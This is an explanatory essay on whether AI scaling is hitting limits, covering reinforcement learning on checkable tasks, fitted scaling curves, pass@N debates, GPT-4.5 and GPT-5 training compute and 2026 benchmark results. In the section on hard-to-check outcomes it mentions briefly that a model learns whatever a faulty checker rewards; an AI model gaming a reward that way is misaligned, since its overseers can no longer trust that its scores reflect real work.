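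### How tightly imitation limits a model

A model can sometimes outperform the people it imitates. Suppose 25 writers answer a question with two options, each independently choosing correctly 60% of the time. A model that gives each answer as often as the writers do would also be right 60% of the time, but one that always gives their most common answer would be right about 85% of the time. Choosing the most common answer doesn't help when the writers share a mistake. A corpus also contains more knowledge than any one of its authors has.

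A laboratory report describes what someone did and what happened, so its reader can learn about an intervention without performing it. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) argues that experimental data in a scientific paper remain interventional for someone who only reads it, and tests whether a model can learn how to experiment from such records.

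Their simplest environment had five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed in every episode. The agent could first set each variable and watch the others, and then had to make one chosen variable as large as possible. During training, it never acted itself and only learned to predict the actions of an expert that experimented and then used the results.

D never influenced E in the training data, even indirectly, but in the tests it was either the strongest influence on E or on the path from the strongest influence to E. The agent discovered this link through its own experiments and earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices were closer to the optimal ones than to those of four simpler rules, two of which used correlations. In a version with ten variables, it also learned to experiment only on the five marked as relevant, even for combinations absent from training.

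Lampinen and colleagues then used a harder environment, in which the agent saw images and had to work out whether colour, shape or texture determined the reward. Agents learned better when they also had to predict written explanations of what each experiment showed. Explanations helped even when the recorded examples were completely ambiguous because every rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture. Agents trained on these examples to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape.

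Finally, they gave a text version of the task to Chinchilla, which had been trained only to predict text. Its prompt contained four worked examples in which two of the three properties mattered. Chinchilla could then experiment correctly when the third property mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

The conditions for success were therefore quite demanding:

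- The records had to include interventions and their results, usually by an expert.
- The harder tasks needed explanations, or were much harder to learn without them.
- The model had to be able to intervene when tested, because watching the variables was not enough.

These were also small systems with few possible actions, and Lampinen and colleagues expect active training to produce more robust strategies. But the results show that a model trained on records can do more than repeat the causal facts it has read. From the records, the agent learned how to experiment, and it then discovered through its own actions that D influenced E. Recorded data can prepare a model for interaction in this way, but it cannot supply facts that are neither in the records nor implied by them.

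### How reinforcement learning makes new data

Reinforcement learning has made training itself less static. On tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, a common version works as follows:

1. The model writes several attempts at each problem, often 16.
2. A program checks each attempt and gives it a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise.
3. The training algorithm subtracts the average reward for that problem. If four of the 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so correct attempts score 0.75 and the others −0.25.
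4. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and attempts with negative scores less likely. The updated model then makes new attempts.

The model generates these attempts during training, and they change as it does. Comparing attempts at the same problem also avoids the difficulty in the hospital example, where the patients who took the drug differed from those who did not. The fixed-data premise therefore holds for pretraining but not for all of current training.

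Part of the process usually remains static, because people choose the problems and the checking program in advance. Each attempt also provides little new information, since a verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit, even if the attempt runs to thousands of tokens. This supports the objection about data efficiency. But the same problems can be reused many times. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) compared runs with the same total amount of training on smaller or larger sets of mathematics problems. Using each problem up to 25 times did no noticeable harm, although using it 100 times caused overfitting. In pretraining, by contrast, repeated text loses much of its value well before 25 passes.

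This stage used little compute at first. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) for it, equal to 3.75% of its pretraining compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI then used more than ten times as much compute on this stage for o3 as for o1.

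### Scaling curves with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues carried out the largest of these scaling studies, using over 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 others from the same collection. They fitted its average success rate $R$ to an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^b}.$$

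- $C$ is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and $R_0$ is the success rate before it.
- $R_{\max}$ is the ceiling that the success rate approaches with unlimited compute.
- $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain.
- $b$ sets how steeply the curve rises. With $b = 2$, about the value for their best recipe in shorter runs, the model makes 90% of the gain by three times $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 99% by ten times.

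They fitted the S-shaped curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, leaving out the first 1,500. It predicted the next 50,000 closely and gave a ceiling of 0.645. A power law with its own ceiling, fitted to the same points, predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the power law's ceiling to 0.74, while the S-shaped curve still gave 0.645. The two formulas have almost the same shape far above $C_{\text{mid}}$, so they differ mainly in how they fit the early part of the run.

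This is saturation in the strict sense, but the fit is for a fixed model and set of training problems, and changing the recipe can move the ceiling. In an earlier version of the recipe, more precise arithmetic in the final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer attempts also raised it, but slowed progress at first. A much larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with one sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. As with a fixed text corpus, a plateau under one recipe does not show the limit of the method.

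Tan and colleagues found a different pattern in models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The error rate fell as a power law of compute, with no floor, and a fit to the smaller models closely predicted the results of the largest. Larger models learned faster, but the exponent levelled off as $K/(1 + N_0/N)$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, $K$ is the exponent's upper limit and $N_0$ is the size at which the exponent reaches half that limit. Beyond 32 billion parameters, extra size sped up learning much less. These results do not contradict Khatri and colleagues', because a formula with no floor cannot show whether performance has a ceiling.

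Shen and colleagues used chess, where every move can be checked, to study how pretraining affects the later gains from reinforcement learning. They pretrained models on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then rewarded them for solving puzzles correctly. Models with lower pretraining loss did better after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and those that had seen more games also improved faster. As the total budget grew, the best share to use for reinforcement learning grew too, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. Reinforcement learning therefore added to what the models had learned from human games but did not make those games unnecessary.

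Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both an S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, the most recent comparison of the formulas. The two were often almost indistinguishable over the fitted range. When they continued training to nearly twice the compute, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one also trained on 5,000 programming problems levelled off, as the S-shaped curve predicted. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics but less so for programming and planning.

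| Study | Range of the fit and its test | Fitted form | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues | 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, tested to 100,000 | S-shaped curve | 0.645 |
| Tan and colleagues | 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, tested at 72 billion | Power law in error | None in the formula |
| Shen and colleagues | 1,000 to 5,000 training steps, four models with 20 million to 680 million parameters | Straight line in log compute | None, because the runs stop early |
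| Cheng and colleagues | 200 training steps, tested to 350 | S-shaped curve and straight line | Depends on the training problems |

A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so the straight line must bend eventually, but a short run cannot show where. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports power laws for the best model size and training settings at each level of compute. These laws describe how best to use a given amount of compute, and they do not show where performance levels off either.

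### Whether it adds abilities or draws them out

A ceiling would be easier to explain if reinforcement learning only made a model more consistent at what it could already do. Researchers test this with pass@N, which counts the problems a model solves at least once in $N$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of solving it at least once is $1 - (1-p)^N$.

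A pretrained model might solve one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 1%. Its average pass@1 is 15.5%, but with 1,024 attempts at each problem it will almost certainly solve both. If reinforcement learning raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45%, but pass@1024 falls to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported that the range of problems models could solve often narrowed during reinforcement learning, and that the pretrained models could already produce the reasoning the trained ones used. Six popular algorithms gave similar results. Training on the output of a stronger model did add new patterns of reasoning. The researchers concluded that current reinforcement learning methods had not gone beyond the pretrained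 model, but left open whether other methods could.

Part of the explanation may be that a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, all 16 attempts in a group fail 98% of the time. Every score in such a group is zero, so the group has no effect on training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that standard training stalls on such problems, and that a suitable sequence of problems can help a model get past them.

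Shen and colleagues could examine individual moves because chess has a correct answer at each step. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened good moves that the model already tended to play. On hard puzzles, it sometimes led the model to play correct moves that it had almost never played before, but it also strengthened wrong moves. Pass@1 improved throughout, while pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger models.

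Cheng and colleagues found that training raised coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts, on some tests and lowered it on others. Training a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics raised its coverage over 1,024 attempts (pass@1024) from 34% to 51% on a planning task called BoxNet, but lowered it on a set of competition mathematics problems. Adding programming problems to the training reversed the direction of the change on a programming test. Coverage was more likely to grow where the pretrained model rarely succeeded.

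They also compared the strategies used before and after training, with 16 answers per model to each of 240 questions. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear among the pretrained model's answers to that question. On one programming problem, for instance, the pretrained model always compared every pair of positions, while the trained model usually used a faster search.

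That is weaker evidence of new strategies than it may seem, because a strategy the pretrained model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time. Cheng and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model, that changing how often existing strategies appear can widen or narrow coverage, so a higher pass@1024 does not show that training created new strategies.

The dispute also depends on what counts as already having an ability. A language model normally gives every possible text some probability, however small, so in a trivial sense it can already produce any proof. But if training raises the chance of a correct proof from one in a billion to one in two, most people would say it has added an ability. Current evidence suggests that standard training mainly makes existing strategies more reliable, and sometimes makes very rare ones usable. It does not show that the pretrained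 model's abilities are a general limit on what training can achieve.

### Outcomes that are slow or hard to check

Most of this evidence comes from tasks that a program can mark in seconds, and success on them does not always carry over to other tasks. Tan and colleagues' models improved on unfamiliar mathematics problems, but barely on programming or science questions, and the larger ones got worse at logic puzzles. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reports that when two models were trained on the same mathematics problems, one often improved on other tasks where the other got worse.

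*SARL* (2026) calls the dependence on objective answers a bottleneck, because many questions have no agreed answer for a program to check. A faulty checker is also a problem, because the model learns whatever earns the reward. Waiting for physical outcomes takes time too. Ding and Wang note that the slowest real-world test limits how quickly a system can confirm an improvement. Khatri and colleagues' longest run had 7,400 training steps. If each step waited a day for a laboratory result, the run would take about 20 years, even if all the experiments in a step ran at once.

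People can sometimes provide the missing check. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a programming assistant at Tencent on what developers did after seeing its suggestions. Once a developer had finished with a piece of code, the system used the final version as the answer the assistant should have given. Developers accepted 25.7% of suggestions before this training and 35.7% afterwards. Performance kept improving as the researchers added data, with no sign of saturation in the range they tested.

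The experiment shows that a model can improve by training on fresh data from its own use where no automatic check exists. But the assistant was still learning to reproduce code that people had written or approved, so the result does not show that it could outperform those people.

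## What larger training runs have delivered

When people say that scaling has hit a wall, they usually mean the largest commercial models, whose developers publish much less than academic researchers do. The economist Scott Sumner made a simple version of the argument in Econlib's *the importance of diminishing returns* in November 2024. He wrote that someone who has absorbed ten good economics books knows a lot of economics, and that reading a hundred more would probably not even double that knowledge. He expected language models to have the same problem, and Bloomberg had just reported that three leading companies were seeing diminishing returns from their newest models.

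Gwern Branwen, who wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis*, replied in the comments that returns had diminished from the start. Developers knew the rate of decline from power laws, which they used to plan their models. In *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, he argues that scaling is in trouble only if large models do worse than the power laws predict.

### What ten times the compute should buy

The predicted gains are small. If a developer divides compute $C$ between parameters and data in the best way, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula implies

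$$L - E \propto C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

Exponents of 0.34 and 0.28 imply an exponent of about 0.15 for compute. Increasing compute tenfold therefore removes 30% of the reducible loss, and increasing it a hundredfold removes about half.

GPT-4 took an estimated $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train. The formula predicts a total loss of about 1.83 nats for that much compute and 1.79 for ten times as much. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the constants to their own training text and methods, not OpenAI's, so only the size of the change matters here. A tenfold increase in compute that followed the law exactly would lower the total loss by about 2%, so a user's first impression is a poor test of whether scaling still works.

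A developer can test a scaling law properly because it has smaller runs to fit the law to. *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) points out that OpenAI said it had predicted GPT-4's performance from models that used up to 10,000 times less compute. Outsiders rarely have the data to repeat such a test on newer models.

### Ord's scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the power laws were bad news even when models followed them. In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he starts from Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for compute, 0.050, and defines accuracy $a$ as one divided by the loss. If loss is proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, then

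$$C \propto a^{20}.$$

Doubling accuracy therefore takes about a million ($2^{20}$) times the compute. In Kaplan and colleagues' graph, loss falls from 6 to 3 as compute grows a millionfold. Data has to grow as the 11th power of accuracy and parameters as the 13th. Ord notes that computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the resources it required grew this steeply.

He sees the same pattern in finished models. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. In most fields, people would expect 70 times the resources to bring at least a visible improvement. OpenAI's charts for o1, an early reasoning model, show its accuracy on competition mathematics rising in a straight line, but the compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal gain requires multiplying the compute by a fixed factor.

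The figure of a million assumes that loss is measured from zero, which no model can reach. If loss is measured from the floor instead, halving it takes about 90 times the compute. The blogger dynomight estimates in *First principles on AI scaling* that halving a reducible loss of 0.24 would raise the price of a training run from about $2.5 million to $230 million. Ord says that Hoffmann and colleagues' results make scaling look even worse, because the loss in those results falls more slowly than a power law. The floor can explain this, since a model near its floor has little loss left to remove. Neither calculation measures how much the improvement is worth to a buyer.

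Ord accepts that a model's economic value may rise quickly while technical measures improve slowly. If the next model costs 70 times as much to train but earns 100 times as much, the developer should build it, even if the scaling exponent is poor. He thinks early advocates of scaling were impressed because compute had so much room to grow, and because a system that could replace much of human labour would justify enormous spending. He concludes that AI has improved impressively over time but not relative to the resources spent.

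OpenAI has since published figures that suggest small reductions in loss can matter a great deal. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the loss of the company's base models (models that have finished pretraining but not the later stages of training). GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason productively in written steps. Models below 0.8 have shown major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. A drop in loss from 0.99 to 0.8 reduces a model's uncertainty from the equivalent of 2.7 equally likely next tokens to 2.2.

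These abilities also depended on later training, so lower loss doesn't fully explain them. Pachocki adds that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. The figures support the view that a small reduction in loss can be valuable, but a developer can't use them to calculate the value of the next reduction.

### Orion and GPT-4.5

Branwen was responding to rumours about Orion, OpenAI's planned successor to GPT-4. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* collects accounts that anonymous employees gave reporters in 2024. Orion matched GPT-4 after a quarter of its training, but the finished model improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Employees at Google and Anthropic described similar disappointments with the next Gemini and Claude 3.5 Opus. OpenAI's Sam Altman said, "There is no wall," and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said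 he saw no evidence of levelling off.

The detail about the first quarter sounds worse than it is. The rest of the run could only quadruple the compute, while GPT-4 had used about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Branwen listed several things that might have gone wrong, which have very different implications:

- Training might have become unstable.
- The model might have trained normally but predicted text less well than the power law said it should.
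- OpenAI might have lacked the chips for a big enough jump. Branwen would not have been surprised by subtle gains from ten times the compute.
- The model might have predicted text as well as expected without getting better at difficult questions.
- It might have scored well on benchmarks without seeming more useful to customers.

Scaling laws for loss describe how well models predict text, so only worse text prediction than expected would count directly against them. Poor test scores despite a good loss would instead weaken the evidence that loss tracks ability.

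OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and many people found it disappointing. Its launch video showed small gains over GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time, and worse results than o3-mini, a small reasoning model that cost about one-fiftieth as much. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, gives GPT-4.5's price as 15 times GPT-4o's for input and 10 times for output. About six weeks after the launch, OpenAI announced it would withdraw the model.

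The available estimates favour the third explanation on Branwen's list. GPT-4.5 used roughly ten times GPT-4's compute, about half the jump between earlier GPT generations on a logarithmic scale. It also came out after two years of improved GPT-4 models and after the first reasoning models, so customers compared it with those rather than the original GPT-4.

In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow tried a version of Branwen's test with public data. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, within eight months in 2024, so their training methods probably differed little. tmychow fitted a trend line to their benchmark scores against pretraining compute and extended it to GPT-4.5, which scored on or above the line.

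That is reasonable evidence that scaling didn't collapse at GPT-4.5. tmychow also got similar results by starting from GPT-4's scores and allowing for a fourfold gain in efficiency each year. The evidence that there was no shortfall at all is weaker, because better data or later training could have raised GPT-4.5's scores enough to hide one. A benchmark comparison can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training unless someone tests the base models.

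### Why GPT-5 was not a larger test

GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, concludes in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor, unlike every earlier GPT model. It attributes this to reasoning training. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on later training. Reasoning methods made later training so productive that a model could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining.

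In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that once spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on later training. The tenfold saving on pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more time, experiments and training data than it had, and rivals were releasing better programming models.

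Chips were also scarce. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* examines a pretraining run of $10^{27}$ operations, the next step if GPT-5 had followed the old pattern. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. The run would have occupied at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, for about three months, while the company also needed chips to serve customers and test new methods.

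GPT-5 is therefore weak evidence of what a larger pretraining run would have achieved. But it beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, which shows that training compute is a poor guide to ability when methods change. Conversely, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model had used, but assessors did not find it clearly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

### The loss curve OpenAI published

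Pachocki's November 2026 post contains the most direct public evidence about pretraining since GPT-4. It graphs the loss of OpenAI's base models over time on what Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes as a fixed, held-out snapshot of company code.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from reasoning and other post-training methods. Pretraining started improving again with GPT-5.3, and the loss had fallen a long way by GPT-6.2.

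Pretraining compute grew little during the flat stretch, so the flatness may not reflect a limit to scaling. Epoch AI found that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, tripling compute removes only about 16% of the reducible loss. More efficient algorithms should have lowered the loss further, so OpenAI may have used some of the efficiency gains to make its models smaller and cheaper.

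The shape of the curve could also be partly an artefact. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, and the loss per token can rise even when the model predicts the text equally well. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve, but he reports that Ord worries about a measurement artefact. OpenAI also acknowledges that its held-out sample is small.

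Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the graph as confirmation that pretraining still works, though he would like to see it plotted against training compute, as Branwen's test requires. A lower loss in 2026 rules out the claim that OpenAI's pretraining had reached a permanent plateau in 2025, but it does not show whether the loss fell as far as a power law predicts for the extra compute. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the company credits the faster decline mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, without separating their effects.

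### A scaling wall on an exam

In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) claims to locate a scaling wall by plotting scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, against training compute. The curve reaches 90%, Shukla's proxy for AGI, at $10^{25}$ operations and 95% at $5.6 \times 10^{25}$. At $10^{25}$ operations, it rises at a rate of 12 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, and that rate falls by a factor of about 3.6 with each further tenfold increase. Shukla concludes that scale alone is no longer a path to AGI.

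A percentage score has to flatten as it approaches 100%, so scores on this benchmark would level off even if models kept improving. Shukla puts the ceiling near 95%, but the stated rates imply one near 99%, which would mean the plateau mostly reflects the test's maximum score. A slope that starts at 12 points and shrinks 3.6-fold each time adds about 9 points in total to the initial 90%.

Shukla also fits the S-shaped curve to only two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1, which come from different companies and were trained differently after pretraining. Once the curve's ceiling is set, two points are enough to determine its position and steepness, but neither is left over to test the fit. The chart also includes GPT-4 Turbo, which is far below 90% even though GPT-4, an earlier version, used an estimated twice the compute that the curve requires for 90%.

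Shukla also uses the wrong exponent for compute. The value used, 0.34, is Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent for parameters, and their exponent for compute is about 0.15. Ten times the compute removes 54% of the reducible loss with an exponent of 0.34 but only 30% with 0.15, so the fitted curve rises too early and flattens too soon. If 90% on this exam indicated AGI, the curve would imply that AGI was achievable with training runs that companies had already completed.

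### The record since 2024

Measures with higher ceilings show continued and sometimes very fast improvement. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, using the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI agents, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. ARC-AGI-3 tests models in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems.

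| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 125.8 (GPT-4, March 2023); 150 (GPT-5, August 2025) | 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| METR time horizon | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4); 214 minutes (GPT-5) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard software | 0.5% (best model, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
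| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (best model, July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The index rose by about 10 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, which shows no slowdown. The figures come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its 2026 page on Astra.

METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the latest figure is only a lower bound. A correction in March 2026 also cut the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. An error of that size is far too small to explain the rise from minutes to many hours, but METR's data can't show whether the trend continued through the second half of 2026.

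Between the two results, Epoch AI corrected errors in the FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43, so the scores are not strictly comparable. When Astra reached 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The test had run out of difficult problems, so its saturation does not show that the model had stopped improving.

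ARC-AGI-3 scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes information to the model and manages what it remembers. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses memory features designed by OpenAI. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* gives OpenAI's figure as 98.6%, with a warning that other models' setups differed.

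OpenAI has already released a successor to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, and 9 points higher on a test of scientific computing, both at less than a third of the cost. These are a developer's claims about its own product, and the lower cost per task could as easily come from a smaller model, shorter answers or better software as from more training.

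### Where the gains came from

A new model usually differs from the last one in several ways at once. Each source of improvement has some evidence of its own:

| Source | Evidence that it matters | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute | Among models with the same training recipe, ability rises steadily with the logarithm of compute | Few developers release such families |
| Data selection and conventional post-training | Some 2024 models matched or beat GPT-4 at a quarter to an eighth of its size | Model sizes are estimates from price and speed |
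| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | About a tenth of the pretraining gives the same performance | The saving varies between benchmarks |
| Compute at the time of answering | o1's mathematics scores rise with the logarithm of this compute | Further gains need exponentially more compute |
| Tools and surrounding software | Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score rises from 62.7% to 99.9% | One benchmark, close to its maximum |

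The harness result isolates one cause most clearly, because the model stayed the same. It shows how much of a headline score can come from something other than training.

Researchers often combine compute and algorithmic efficiency into one measure, effective compute. An algorithm that halves the compute needed for a given ability counts as doubling effective compute. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that each year hardware improves about 1.5-fold, spending on it grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Together, these multiply effective compute by about 11 a year, which the paper rounds down to 10.

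The factors multiply, so their shares of the growth are calculated from their logarithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms account for about 45% of the growth and physical compute for 55%. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a central estimate of ninefold algorithmic progress a year among the most efficient models, with a range from 3 to 40 times. At ninefold, algorithms' share would be about 62%. These estimates are too uncertain to settle whether scale or better methods contributed more.

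Even precise measurements might not give a unique split between gains from compute and gains from algorithms. Davidson, in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), explains that some algorithms help more at larger scales. In his invented example, mixture of experts, an architecture that uses only part of the network for each token, is worth 1.1 times the compute in a run of $10^{20}$ operations and 4 times in a run of $10^{25}$. If a developer adopts it while scaling up from the smaller run to the larger one, a researcher who measures its benefit at the small scale would attribute almost all of the improvement to compute, while one who measures it at the large scale would attribute a fourfold gain to the architecture.

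*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most algorithmic progress from 2017 to 2023 to two innovations whose benefits grow with scale. Researchers replaced older LSTM networks with transformers, and later adopted Hoffmann and colleagues' balance between parameters and data. The estimate involves extrapolation and is sensitive to the exponent for LSTMs. If the estimate is right, Ord's claim that better algorithms leave the exponent unchanged is too strong, because an algorithm whose advantage grows with compute improves the rate at which performance rises with compute as well as the starting point.

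*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates the effects of scale, shared advances, each company's private techniques and differences between individual models. It finds that private techniques matter less for improving the most capable models than for making smaller models efficient. This suggests that scale still drove the performance of the best models in its data, but the finding can't be extended to later models whose compute is unknown.

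There seem to be no public estimates of the training compute behind the closed frontier models of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* says that OpenAI trained Astra on 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, but the amount of compute also depends on how long the run lasted and how efficiently it used the chips. Nobody outside the company knows that efficiency or how OpenAI divided the time between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

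A model's final training run also excludes much of the compute used to develop it. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Some of what looks like algorithmic progress therefore came from compute. The 2026 results are strong evidence that AI development as a whole has not stalled, but we cannot tell from them how much of the improvement larger pretraining runs alone would have produced.

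### What forecasters expect

Patel's essay records the dispute as it stood before reasoning models. He wrote it as a debate between an invented believer and an invented sceptic, and put the odds at 70% that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would together reach AGI by 2040, and 30% that the sceptic was right. He thought a model that reached the irreducible loss would be intelligent enough to automate most cognitive work, but was unsure whether developers could get close to that loss without enough text.

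Some of the sceptic's evidence now looks weak. The sceptic estimated that an AI able to write a scientific paper would need $10^{35}$ operations, five billion times GPT-4's compute. Genewein and colleagues describe OpenAI models that have since generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, many with proofs that a computer can check. These models must have used far less compute than the sceptic estimated, because no company could have afforded anything like $10^{35}$ operations. But they also use reinforcement learning and extra compute while answering, so their success does not show that pretraining alone would have been enough.

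Pachocki is among the most prominent people who expect pretraining to keep producing major advances. He predicts that OpenAI's models will gain further new abilities when their loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, though he says the company doesn't know what those abilities will be. He also thinks AI researchers could find a rapid series of fundamental improvements to pretraining as soon as 2027. Like Patel, he expects progress from scale together with better methods, and few recent forecasts rely on scaling up an unchanged method.

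Others expect scaling to keep working but don't think it will be enough. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, but describes leading researchers who have left large companies to try something else. Yann LeCun says scaling language models will not lead to human-level AI. Ilya Sutskever, who helped establish the importance of scale, says the field has returned to an "age of research", with much bigger computers.

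In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus treats recent comments by company leaders as support for his long-standing view. But in the remark Marcus quotes, Altman only bets that an undiscovered architecture could bring as large a gain as transformers brought over LSTMs. That doesn't imply that current methods have stopped working or could never reach AGI.

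A more specific objection is that progress has become narrow. Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* that language models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and programming, where people have already built precise abstractions. They propose small specialist models that learn from structured knowledge in each field, and another model that directs questions to them. Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI after eight months to sell training data, also thinks current models generalise poorly. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*, he cites GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate of about 30% on complex bioinformatics analyses and expects companies to spend over $100 billion on targeted data. He has a commercial interest in that forecast. The Cambridge researcher Adam Hunt makes a similar argument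 about specialisation, but is only about 40% confident in it.

People who hold these views accept that scores in mathematics and programming will keep rising, so uneven performance is better evidence for their position than a plateau would be. The strongest counterevidence would be large gains on tasks that had neither automatic rewards nor specially collected training data.

A third group expects the improvement itself to slow. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) relates that Stanford's AI100 project, a long-running study of AI and its effects, says in its 2026 report that scaling is hitting limits. In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord said he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". One reason, from his argument about resources, is that companies cannot multiply their spending indefinitely. Releasing a model with 100 times the compute every two years requires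 capacity to grow tenfold each year, a rate that You calls unrealistic. In 2025, Epoch AI expected growth in training compute to recover after GPT-5, though perhaps not for long.

Genewein and colleagues say that effective compute could grow a thousandfold by the end of the decade, or that the current approach could reach its natural limits by then. They also point out that exponential growth in compute might bring only linear growth in ability, in which case progress could feel steady or slow even while the inputs kept growing.

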